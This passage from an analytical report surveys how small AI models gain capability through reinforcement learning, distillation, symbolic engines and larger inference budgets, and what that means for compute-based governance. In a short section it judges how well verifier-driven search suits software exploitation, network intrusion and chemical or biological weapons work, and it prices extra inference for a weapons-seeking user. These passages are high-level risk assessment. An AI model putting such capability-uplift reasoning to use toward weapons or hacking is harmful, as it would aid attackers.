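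The same method worked poorly on small models at first. DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. They repeated themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in maths did better, scoring 22.3% compared with 7.9% for a version with ordinary fine-tuning. By 2026, developers could use reinforcement learning on much smaller models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes using it on models with as few as 0.9 billion parameters, after earlier training on text that included worked reasoning.

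### Distillation from a stronger reasoner

A small model can also learn from a stronger model's solutions. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on them, without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the smaller model to predict every token of R1's working, which gives it far more to learn from than a single right-or-wrong result per attempt.

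A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6%.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that distillation could work with very few examples. They collected 59,029 questions and had a Gemini reasoning model answer them. They then discarded badly formatted questions and most of those that two smaller models could answer, and picked 1,000 from a wide range of subjects. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $14 at $2 per chip-hour. Gemini's final answer was correct in only 54% of the examples, so the Qwen model probably learned how to work through problems more than it learned facts.

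The table compares these models with GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, and o1-mini, which does. The o1-mini figures are OpenAI's own.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| o1-mini | Not published | 70.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
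| R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| s1-32B | 32 billion | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Four months after o1-mini's release, the 14-billion-parameter model roughly matched it. The smallest model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME. However, it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA's science questions and about half as high on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

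Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long s1 reasoned. Their software cut the reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, and extended it by replacing that marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it recounted and found three. Extending the reasoning raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more of the 30 problems. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and too many could send the model into a loop.

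Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that accuracy appears to rise with length mostly because cutting a model's reasoning short lowers its score. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished therefore adds little. However, models that learn to write longer solutions during reinforcement learning exceed their earlier best scores.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

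Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the original models solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly favours solutions the model could already produce, whereas distillation can add new ones.

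The training method gives some reason to expect this. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 solutions has a 28% chance of including a correct one. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, so the model would almost never receive a useful reward for that problem. Skills it learns on easier problems could still raise its chances on harder ones.

Other researchers found evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed to solve no matter how many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which inflates the original model's score when it has many attempts. When they counted only solutions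 with sound reasoning, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the original.

The s1 results suggest that the model had much of its ability before the extra training. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that 1,000 examples could not have produced a competitive reasoning model otherwise. A later version, s1.1, replaced the Gemini solutions with ones from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). In Epoch AI's data, s1.1 scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, slightly higher than the model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples. On the AIME, however, the original s1 scored 16 points lower than DeepSeek's model.

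Even if reinforcement learning improves only reliability, the effect can be large on tasks with many steps. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one with a 99% chance finishes it 82% of the time. Someone could get much of that benefit without the training by resampling the model at each step, but only if they had a quick, accurate test of whether the step succeeded.

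### The small models of 2026

The table matches recent small models with the first frontier model to reach the same GPQA Diamond score. The release dates and most of the scores for the earlier models come from Epoch AI. Each parameter normally takes 2 bytes. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter cuts their memory use to a quarter, sometimes with a loss of accuracy.

| Small model | Hardware | GPQA Diamond | Earlier frontier model | Lag in months |
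|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | Gaming card or laptop, if compressed to about 14 GB | 89.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) or one released up to six months earlier | 6–12 |
| K2-Horizon 32B, November 2026 | Data-centre chip (70 GB), or gaming card if compressed | 82.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, February 2026 | Gaming card | 80.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 11 |
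| K2-Horizon 7B, November 2026 | Gaming card (18 GB) | 75.6% | o3-mini (January 2025) | 22 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B, November 2026 | Gaming card (10 GB) | 68.9% | o1-preview (September 2024) | 26 |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B, November 2026 | Phone (2.2 GB) | 27.3% | GPT-4 (2023) | Over 40 |

The entry for Qwen3.8-27B is a range because Epoch's list ends in August 2025, and no model on it had reached 89% by then. The two Qwen models have the shortest lags. *Show Your Work* (2026) describes running one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, uncompressed on a single RTX 4090 gaming card. The K2-Horizon lags overstate how long small models took to reach those scores, because Qwen3.5-9B had scored within about two points of K2-Horizon 32B nine months earlier.

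In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The best small models of 2026 still fit that estimate. For open models of any size, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag behind the frontier since January 2026 at four months.

Results on broader indexes are similar. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* reports that in April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5-27B the same score as GPT-5 at medium effort, eight months after GPT-5's release. On the version of Artificial Analysis's index in use that August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 (Willison, 2026), level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters.

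### Where the comparison is misleading

Weaker models seem to be catching up partly because of the choice of test. Frontier models now score around 90% on GPQA Diamond and have little room to improve, so weaker models can get close to them on it even if they remain far behind on harder work. On CritPt, a much harder physics test, *K2-Horizon* reports scores of 5.4% for Qwen3.8-27B and 22.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

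Reasoning training also helps in some subjects far more than in others. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, but only R1 had the full reasoning training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for V3. On MMLU's exam questions, R1 scored 90.8% and V3 scored 88.5%, and R1 did slightly worse than V3 on a test of following instructions. The smallest K2-Horizon model solved 48.5% of the 2026 AIME problems but did little better than guessing on GPQA.

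Small models store fewer facts, and longer reasoning can't supply the missing ones. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna had the same score on the broad index, but on a test of factual recall without search, *K2-Horizon* gives 15.6% for Qwen and 40.7% for Luna at medium effort. Retrieval can partly close this gap, as with the search agents in an earlier section.

Leaked test questions could also inflate the scores. DeepSeek checked for this with the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, close to its 2024 score, while GPT-4o solved 13%, so leaked answers can't explain most of R1's lead. Newer models lack such a clear check. The 2026 AIME took place months before K2-Horizon's release, and filters that look for matching phrases can miss reworded questions. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so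 the lag in real use may be longer than the scores suggest.

Results on longer practical tasks are mixed. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3.8-27B, reports that the model scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on command-line work (73.0% against 78.2%) and on writing whole software projects (42.3% against 47.6%), but higher on operating a computer's graphical interface (84.3% against 72.7%). It also scored higher on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, but Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used the published score for Claude, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

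Small models have particular trouble reasoning at length. The K2-Horizon team found that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and added another training stage to counter this. Memory is also a constraint. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a developer ran compressed 30-billion-parameter models on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, but the laptop had to move a lot of data to and from its disk, and the practical limit was often how much context it could handle at a useful speed.

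### Distillation spreads frontier capability

A distilled model depends on a stronger one that already exists. All of DeepSeek's distilled models scored below R1 on the AIME, and s1 scored below its Gemini teacher (56.7% against 60.0%). DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore brings frontier capability to cheaper hardware after a delay, and would have less to transfer if frontier progress stopped.

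The cost is low once a teacher model is available. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per competition maths problem. At that length, 800,000 examples would contain about 7 billion tokens and cost about $21,000 to generate at the $3 per million tokens that Artificial Analysis lists for Qwen3.8 27B. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over those examples with a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 1,500 chip-hours, or about $3,000 by the cost formula in the first section. Discarded solutions, failed runs and repeated passes would add to the total, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier training run.

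A company that sells access to a closed model can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning, but nobody can do this with an open-weight teacher such as R1.

### Iterated distillation

A model can also be trained on its own correct solutions, so that it needs less inference to solve similar problems later. Suppose it solves 2% of a certain kind of problem in one attempt, but most of them within 100. After a developer fine-tunes it on the correct solutions, it might solve 30% in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, the new model can solve harder problems, and the developer can use those solutions for the next round of training.

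In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) attributes the concern about this loop to the philosopher Toby Ord and traces the idea to earlier work by Anthony and colleagues and by Paul Christiano. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way. It searched many possible continuations before each move, then trained its network to choose the same moves with less searching. The improved network made the next search stronger.

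Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence that AI companies run such a loop circumstantial. Companies increasingly train smaller models on more text than would be best for a given training budget. These models need less compute to generate reasoning for the next model, but they also need less to serve customers, so the trend doesn't show which purpose the companies have in mind. Single rounds are easier to document. DeepSeek selected good solutions from a partly trained version of R1, used them for fine-tuning and then ran reinforcement learning again. The K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training. Neither case shows that the gains would continue to accumulate over many rounds.

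The loop also needs a reliable verifier, such as the rules of Go, which determine who won each game. Without one, the developer would train each new model partly on its predecessor's undetected mistakes.

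## Language models paired with symbolic engines

A program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof as reliably as the rules of Go decide a game. A symbolic engine can also do much of the proving, so a language model only has to supply the steps that the engine's rules can't produce.

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a symbolic engine. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for secondary-school students.

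### One problem, step by step

Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C.

1. A person translates the problem into a formal language that has symbols for points, equal lengths, equal angles and so on.
2. The engine applies its rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. With only three points, it doesn't reach the goal.
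3. The language model reads the formal problem and writes one construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
4. The engine resumes. BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, AB equals AC by assumption, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. They therefore have the same three side lengths, so their angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are also the angles of the original triangle, which completes the proof.

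If the engine gets stuck again, the model adds another point, for up to 16 rounds. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and the rules don't indicate which would help. A useless point wastes some computation but can't make the proof wrong, so the model's suggestions don't need to be reliable.

The engine combines "if X, then Y" rules of geometry with algebra. It turns statements about angles, lengths and ratios into linear equations and solves them. For example, a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d imply that b = d.

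### Training data without human proofs

AlphaGeometry's language model has 151 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Very few geometry proofs exist in a formal language, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and ran the symbolic engine on each. For each fact the engine derived, a second procedure worked backwards to find the smallest set of starting facts needed to prove it.

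Some of these proofs used points that the statement being proved didn't mention. For example, if a random diagram had contained the triangle above and the midpoint D, the proof of equal angles would have used D, although the statement involves only A, B and C. The researchers gave the model such points as constructions to learn.

The process ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which involved an extra point. At an assumed 2 cents per processor-hour, this would cost about $144,000.

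### How much the engine does alone

The test set is 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards that the formal language can express. The results in the table come from Trinh and colleagues, and the medallists' averages come from *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). These averages are approximate because they count partial marks as fractions of a problem.

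| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, the best earlier program | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with points from human-written rules | 18 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

The engine solved 14 problems without a language model, and half of those depended on the algebra that Trinh and colleagues had added. With suggestions from GPT-4 it solved 15, and with suggestions from the small specialised model it solved 25. The full system kept up to 512 candidate sets of constructions in each round, but it still solved 21 problems when it kept only 8.

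### Geometry with less neural network

Later results suggest that even the small model was not essential. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's. With points added at random, the engine solved 25 of the 30 problems on an ordinary 64-core machine. The full system, HAGeo, also has no neural network. It favours points with special properties in an accurate diagram, such as places where three or more lines or circles meet, and solved 28.

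Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, which assumes without justification that three points lie on a line. This reduces AlphaGeometry's score to 24. Such an error shouldn't be possible with an exact engine, so they suspect a fault in the engine's implementation.

On a harder set of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 64%, adding points at random solved 50% and AlphaGeometry solved 43%. AlphaGeometry's search was much smaller than in its original test, to fit the same time limit, and it would probably have done better with the full search. Choosing points well mattered more on difficult problems. In the middle of the difficulty scale, HAGeo solved 41% of problems and the other two solved 18% each.

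Older algebraic methods had also been underrated. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) reports that Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, needs very little computation. According to Duan and colleagues, the method solved 15 problems in that work, compared with 10 in the AlphaGeometry comparison. Wu's method also solved some problems that AlphaGeometry could not, and the two together solved 27.

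General-purpose open models can reduce the need for training data. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 100,000 synthetic problems, a thousandth as many as AlphaGeometry used. The fine-tuned model solved 22 of the 30 problems when combined with an engine. Prompting GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to suggest points brought only modest gains.

The highest scores still come from systems with trained models. AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry each solved all 30 problems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) credits TongGeometry's last two solutions to a network that estimates how promising each partial proof is. On a broader set of 50 problems, AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27, compared with 40.9 for an average gold medallist.

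AlphaGeometry2 uses several models based on Google's Gemini, but Chervonyi and colleagues also improved every other part of the system. They extended the formal language to cover 88% of IMO geometry problems, up from 66%, and cut the engine's average time on a set of hard problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. Search was also important. On 26 problems that require adding points to the diagram, the models solved 2 with a single answer and no search, and 9 with 32 samples.

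### Small provers in Lean

Geometry engines work only on geometry, but Lean, a general programming language for mathematics, can check proofs in almost any area of the field. Lean usually can't find a proof by itself, so the language model has to write much more of the proof than in AlphaGeometry.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight provers with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the smaller one proved 84.6% of the theorems within 32 attempts, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4%. The difference is only about 5 of 244 problems, but the smaller prover kept its lead with more attempts.

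This is partly another case of distillation. Lin and colleagues first trained their models on proofs from DeepSeek's provers, including one with 671 billion parameters, which they also ran on 144 H100 chips to generate examples of corrected proofs.

Lean also gives specific error messages, which the provers use to revise failed proofs. When Lin and colleagues allowed up to five revisions and a longer context, the 32-billion-parameter model proved 92.7% of the theorems in 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% in 8,192 attempts without revisions. Removing the error messages lowered performance considerably. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) gives these provers a scaffold that splits a theorem into smaller ones when a direct proof fails.

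The small provers did worse on harder problems. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 university competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model proved 86, while DeepSeek's prover proved 47 with more attempts. Seed-Prover, a closed system from the same period that probably used far more computation, proved 331.

### Search that trains on a single problem

A program can score proposed solutions to many problems that don't call for a proof. AlphaEvolve, a closed Google DeepMind system, keeps a database of programs. It has language models modify promising ones, then scores the results and adds them to the database, without changing the models.

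In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) made a similar search work with an open 8-billion-parameter model. Training the model by reinforcement learning on its own attempts at the problem consistently improved the results. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) took this approach further with TTT-Discover, which runs on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. At each of 50 steps, the model writes 512 solutions, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights.

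Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a good average, but here only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore weights each solution by

weight = e^(β × score) ÷ average of e^(β × score)

A larger β concentrates training on the best solutions. With β = 2, a solution that scores 2 gets about seven times the weight of one that scores 1.

The table compares these two methods with the best earlier results. The last column gives the best of 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b without extra training, the same number of attempts that TTT-Discover makes.

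| Problem | Earlier best | ThetaEvolve | TTT-Discover | Best of 25,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | Not tested | 0.380876 | 0.380906 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50316 | 1.50313 | 1.50287 | 1.51004 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9468 | 0.9591 | 0.9344 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | Not tested | 1,161 | 5,390 |

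Wang and colleagues also claim a record for packing 26 circles into a square, beating the previous one by less than a millionth. TTT-Discover, using an 8-billion-parameter model, matched the best known packing. Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim further records in a past programming contest and in removing noise from single-cell data, but a second program for graphics chips did not beat the best human entry.

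Most of the mathematical improvements are tiny, and the starting point matters. ThetaEvolve reached its autocorrelation record by refining AlphaEvolve's solution, and got only 1.50681 when it started from scratch. Repeated sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem, so training was not essential for that result. Training made a much larger difference on the matrix problem, where it produced a program that ran more than four times as fast as the best one found by sampling.

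A TTT-Discover run costs about $500 and generates roughly 410 million tokens. The $500 covers sampling and training, but testing the solutions can add to it. On the mathematical problems, each program could run for up to ten minutes, so testing 25,600 programs could take more than 4,000 hours of computer time. A ThetaEvolve run of 65 steps, with 512 answers of at most 16,384 tokens per step, would cost up to about $700 at TTT-Discover's price per token, though the two models' prices may differ.

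*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) proposes reducing training compute by training only a small model that suggests changes, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions.

### What the method requires

Trinh and colleagues list what their approach needs in a new field: a formal description of its objects, a way to generate random starting facts, an engine, and a procedure for tracing each conclusion back to the facts behind it. Including the provers and evolutionary searches gives a more general set of conditions:

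- A formal language must express the task. Even AlphaGeometry2's language can't express inequalities or problems with a variable number of points.
- An exact checker must accept right answers and reject wrong ones. For open-ended problems, it must also measure how good an answer is.
- There must be a way to produce training data, such as random theorems or the model's own scored attempts.
- A model or set of rules must be able to narrow the search. If every attempt is equally unpromising, a faster engine only makes failure quicker.

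A solver can find the best solution to a set of equations, but its result can't show whether the equations describe the situation correctly. If a delivery company asks a model to turn its routes into equations, and the model leaves out the limit on each lorry's load, the solver will find a plan that the lorries can't carry out. *StarOR* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by combining several indirect checks, including agreement between different attempts.

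Mistakes in translation are common in mathematics too. Lin and colleagues had people check a sample of unsolved problems from existing Lean datasets, and they judged more than 80% to be wrongly translated. Lin and colleagues' own translation model succeeded on 228 of 300 problems. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator must be impossible to cheat. They had to correct errors in a published evaluator before they could use it.

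### Which dangerous tasks qualify

The table applies these conditions to tasks that matter for catastrophic risk. The entries are judgements, not test results.

| Task | Formal language | Exact checker | Training data | Search a model can narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in software one can run | Yes, the program itself | Yes for crashes and some other faults | Plentiful | Often |
| Breaking into a live network | Partly, since much of it is hidden | Only by trying | Mostly from simulations | Often |
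| Chemical weapons work | Partly, for structures and known reactions | Rarely without experiments | Limited | Sometimes |
| Biological weapons work | Very partly, for sequences and some models | Rarely without experiments | Limited | Unclear |

Parts of software analysis fit well because a program is already a formal object and a computer can run it exactly. People can also insert known faults into programs to create training examples. But a crash doesn't show that a fault is useful to an attacker, and a private copy may differ from the system they want to enter. (A later section covers automated bug finding.)

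Most biology does not suit this pairing. Researchers can write down a genetic sequence exactly, but no set of rules lets a program derive all its effects in a living organism. A model can predict those effects and score sequences, but a search for high scores will also find sequences that the model has scored too highly by mistake. TTT-Discover succeeded on a biology task that avoided this problem, because the task was to clean up measurements that scientists had already made and a program could score the result without any laboratory work.

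### Engineering may be the scarce input

Many people can afford a few hundred dollars of computation, but the systems in this section also depended on specialist work. Trinh and colleagues say that building a strong engine for a new field takes deep knowledge of that field. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate geometry problems, software could automatically convert and verify fewer than 20% of them, and people had to correct many of the rest. Chervonyi and colleagues redesigned the engine's algorithms and rewrote its core to make it fast enough for their larger searches.

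Publication lowers this barrier for anyone who wants to do the same task. Duan, Lin, Wang, Yuksekgonul and their colleagues all released their code, so others can reuse it without repeating the research. Stronger models may also take over some of the work, as they did in Qian and colleagues' experiment.

Someone with a different goal still needs a suitable engine and evaluator. Compilers, debuggers and automated testing tools already provide many of the parts for software. Most of biology has no comparable engine, and a skilled programmer couldn't build one without rules that biologists have yet to discover.

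## How much training compute a larger token budget replaces

Most of the enhancements in the earlier sections use extra inference compute to improve the performance of a trained model. Tokens cost far less than a frontier training run, so it matters how much training they can replace.

### Curves of equal capability

A graph can show training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, with each step along either axis representing a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. Each point represents a model with a given amount of training, run on a given inference budget, and has a score on a given test. A curve of equal capability connects all the points with the same score.

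Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP solves 60% of a set of problems. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might also solve 60% if it uses 30 times as much inference compute, while a model trained with 10²³ FLOP might never reach 60%. If we plot the inference compute needed to reach 60% against training compute, the curve looks like an L with a rounded corner. It is vertical on the left because below some amount of training no inference budget is large enough, and nearly flat on the right because even a very well-trained model has to run at least once to answer. Training and inference compute can replace each other only around the corner.

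In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated the rates at which inference compute can replace training compute, using results on several techniques, including repeated sampling and searching ahead in board games. The table gives the rates they expected for models of GPT-4's generation.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
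|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The last row rests mainly on results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 28 times as much inference compute to match the larger model's performance. With unlimited submissions, inference compute could replace much more training compute, but Villalobos and Atkinson got the largest figures by extending their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and had low confidence in those figures. On an easier set of maths problems,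 extra samples eventually stopped helping. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that there would be few economically important tasks where answers could be checked as easily as with unlimited submissions, but named hacking as a possible one.

The exchange rate also changes with the level of performance. In the board game Hex, a weak AI player needed about 40 times as much search to make up for having only a tenth of the training compute. Near perfect play, 13 times as much search made up for having only a fortieth, because a larger network could not reach perfect play without more search.

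Combining techniques can save more training compute than using one alone, but usually less than the sum of their separate savings. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that combinations save at most two to three orders of magnitude, except on tasks where answers are easy to check.

These estimates predate reasoning models, whose ordinary budgets probably use up part of the range that was still free in 2023.

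### A few tasks or a few million

Because training is a one-time cost, the better side of the trade depends on the number of tasks. Two approximate formulas make the comparison possible:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute = 2 × parameters × tokens processed

A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, 10²⁵ FLOP trains a model of about 290 billion parameters, and 10²⁴ FLOP trains one of about 91 billion. Suppose the larger model uses 100,000 tokens on a task, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the smaller one needs 30 times as much compute for the same task. The smaller model then uses about 95 times as many tokens, because it needs less compute per token. The 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP saved on training equals the extra inference compute for about 5 million tasks.

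A company with millions of customers would pass that number quickly, so it has good reason to train for longer and keep inference cheap. Villalobos and Atkinson expected widely sold models to be near the low-inference end of the curve for this reason, so users could get more out of them by spending more on inference. Someone with ten important tasks can do that at little total cost.

The best model size to train also depends on how many times users will sample from the model. For a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 106 small models to show that, when users sample many times, the best choice was much smaller than the rule of thumb suggests and trained on far more text per parameter. They then trained some models of this kind, which beat conventionally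 sized models with the same training compute.

All of the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for larger models are extrapolations. The tasks were also simple, and the scores were pass@k, which assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer. But the result fits the trend towards smaller models trained on more text. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the conventional optimum has fallen by about 42% per year. One model can therefore provide many more attempts for the same money than another with the same training compute.

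### Ord's argument about controls on training

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that extra inference could give a model trained below a compute threshold the abilities of one trained above it. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. He expects this to happen first on a small number of important tasks, where someone might accept a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

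The example depends on how far inference can keep substituting for training. Ord assumes, based on Villalobos and Atkinson, that ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much training. If that rate held over four orders of magnitude, 10,000 times as much inference would replace between 100 and 10,000 times as much training, with Ord's factor of 1,000 in the middle. But Villalobos and Atkinson expected the trade to last that long only on tasks where answers are easy to check. Ord acknowledges that current techniques often reach plateaus, but says AI companies are pushing these back. For instance, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much o1-mini would have gained from a larger budget.

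Ord also points out an opposite effect. If a model needs a lot of inference to perform well, anyone who downloads its open weights, or steals its closed ones, still has to pay for that inference. The weights are then worth less than those of an equally capable model that is cheap to run. A given number of chips can also run fewer copies. If inference per task rises a hundredfold, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

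High running costs limit large-scale automated work more than they stop a determined user who needs only a few answers. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, and says that inference scaling increases the number of models good enough for that person. Suppose a question normally takes 10,000 tokens. Using 10,000 times as many, or 100 million, would cost $300 at the $3 per million listed for Qwen3.8 27B. A million such questions would cost $300 million. This comparison assumes that the extra tokens actually improve the answer.

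These costs may not stay high, either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues in reply to Ord that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls rapidly, which is the subject of the next section.

### A test on published results

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on public results for many models on four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. He grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

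For models from every half-year he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, so newer models could benefit from larger budgets.

He then compared how many tokens groups of models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. The group trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300, and the group trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders of magnitude.

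The difference in computation may be smaller still, because he counted tokens, not arithmetic operations. If both groups followed the rule of thumb for model size, the less-trained models would use about a third as much arithmetic per token. Fourteen times as many tokens would then require only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. Real models don't follow the rule closely, and developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

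The plateaus don't show that any single model would stop improving with a larger token budget. Most of the data points are different models, each run at its developer's own settings, so a flat curve shows only that the models using the most tokens were not the best ones. The data also leave out repeated sampling, which accounts for the largest savings in Villalobos and Atkinson's table.

Ruiloba Portilla avoids some of these difficulties by comparing the scores of two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at different reasoning-effort settings. OpenAI released both models on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. Both use only part of their network for each token, 3.6 billion parameters in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger, so they use fairly similar amounts of compute per token.

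The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate of these gains comes from only two settings, low and high effort, so the exact ratios are unreliable. A model already close to the top score has little left to gain, which may partly explain why the smaller model gained more on easier tests.

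In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the larger model gained more per token on the harder benchmarks and the smaller one gained least, so extra tokens were a poorer replacement for training there. He concludes the opposite, that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks. If the pattern in his data holds in general, a large budget will help a weaker model most on tasks it can already partly do.

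### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

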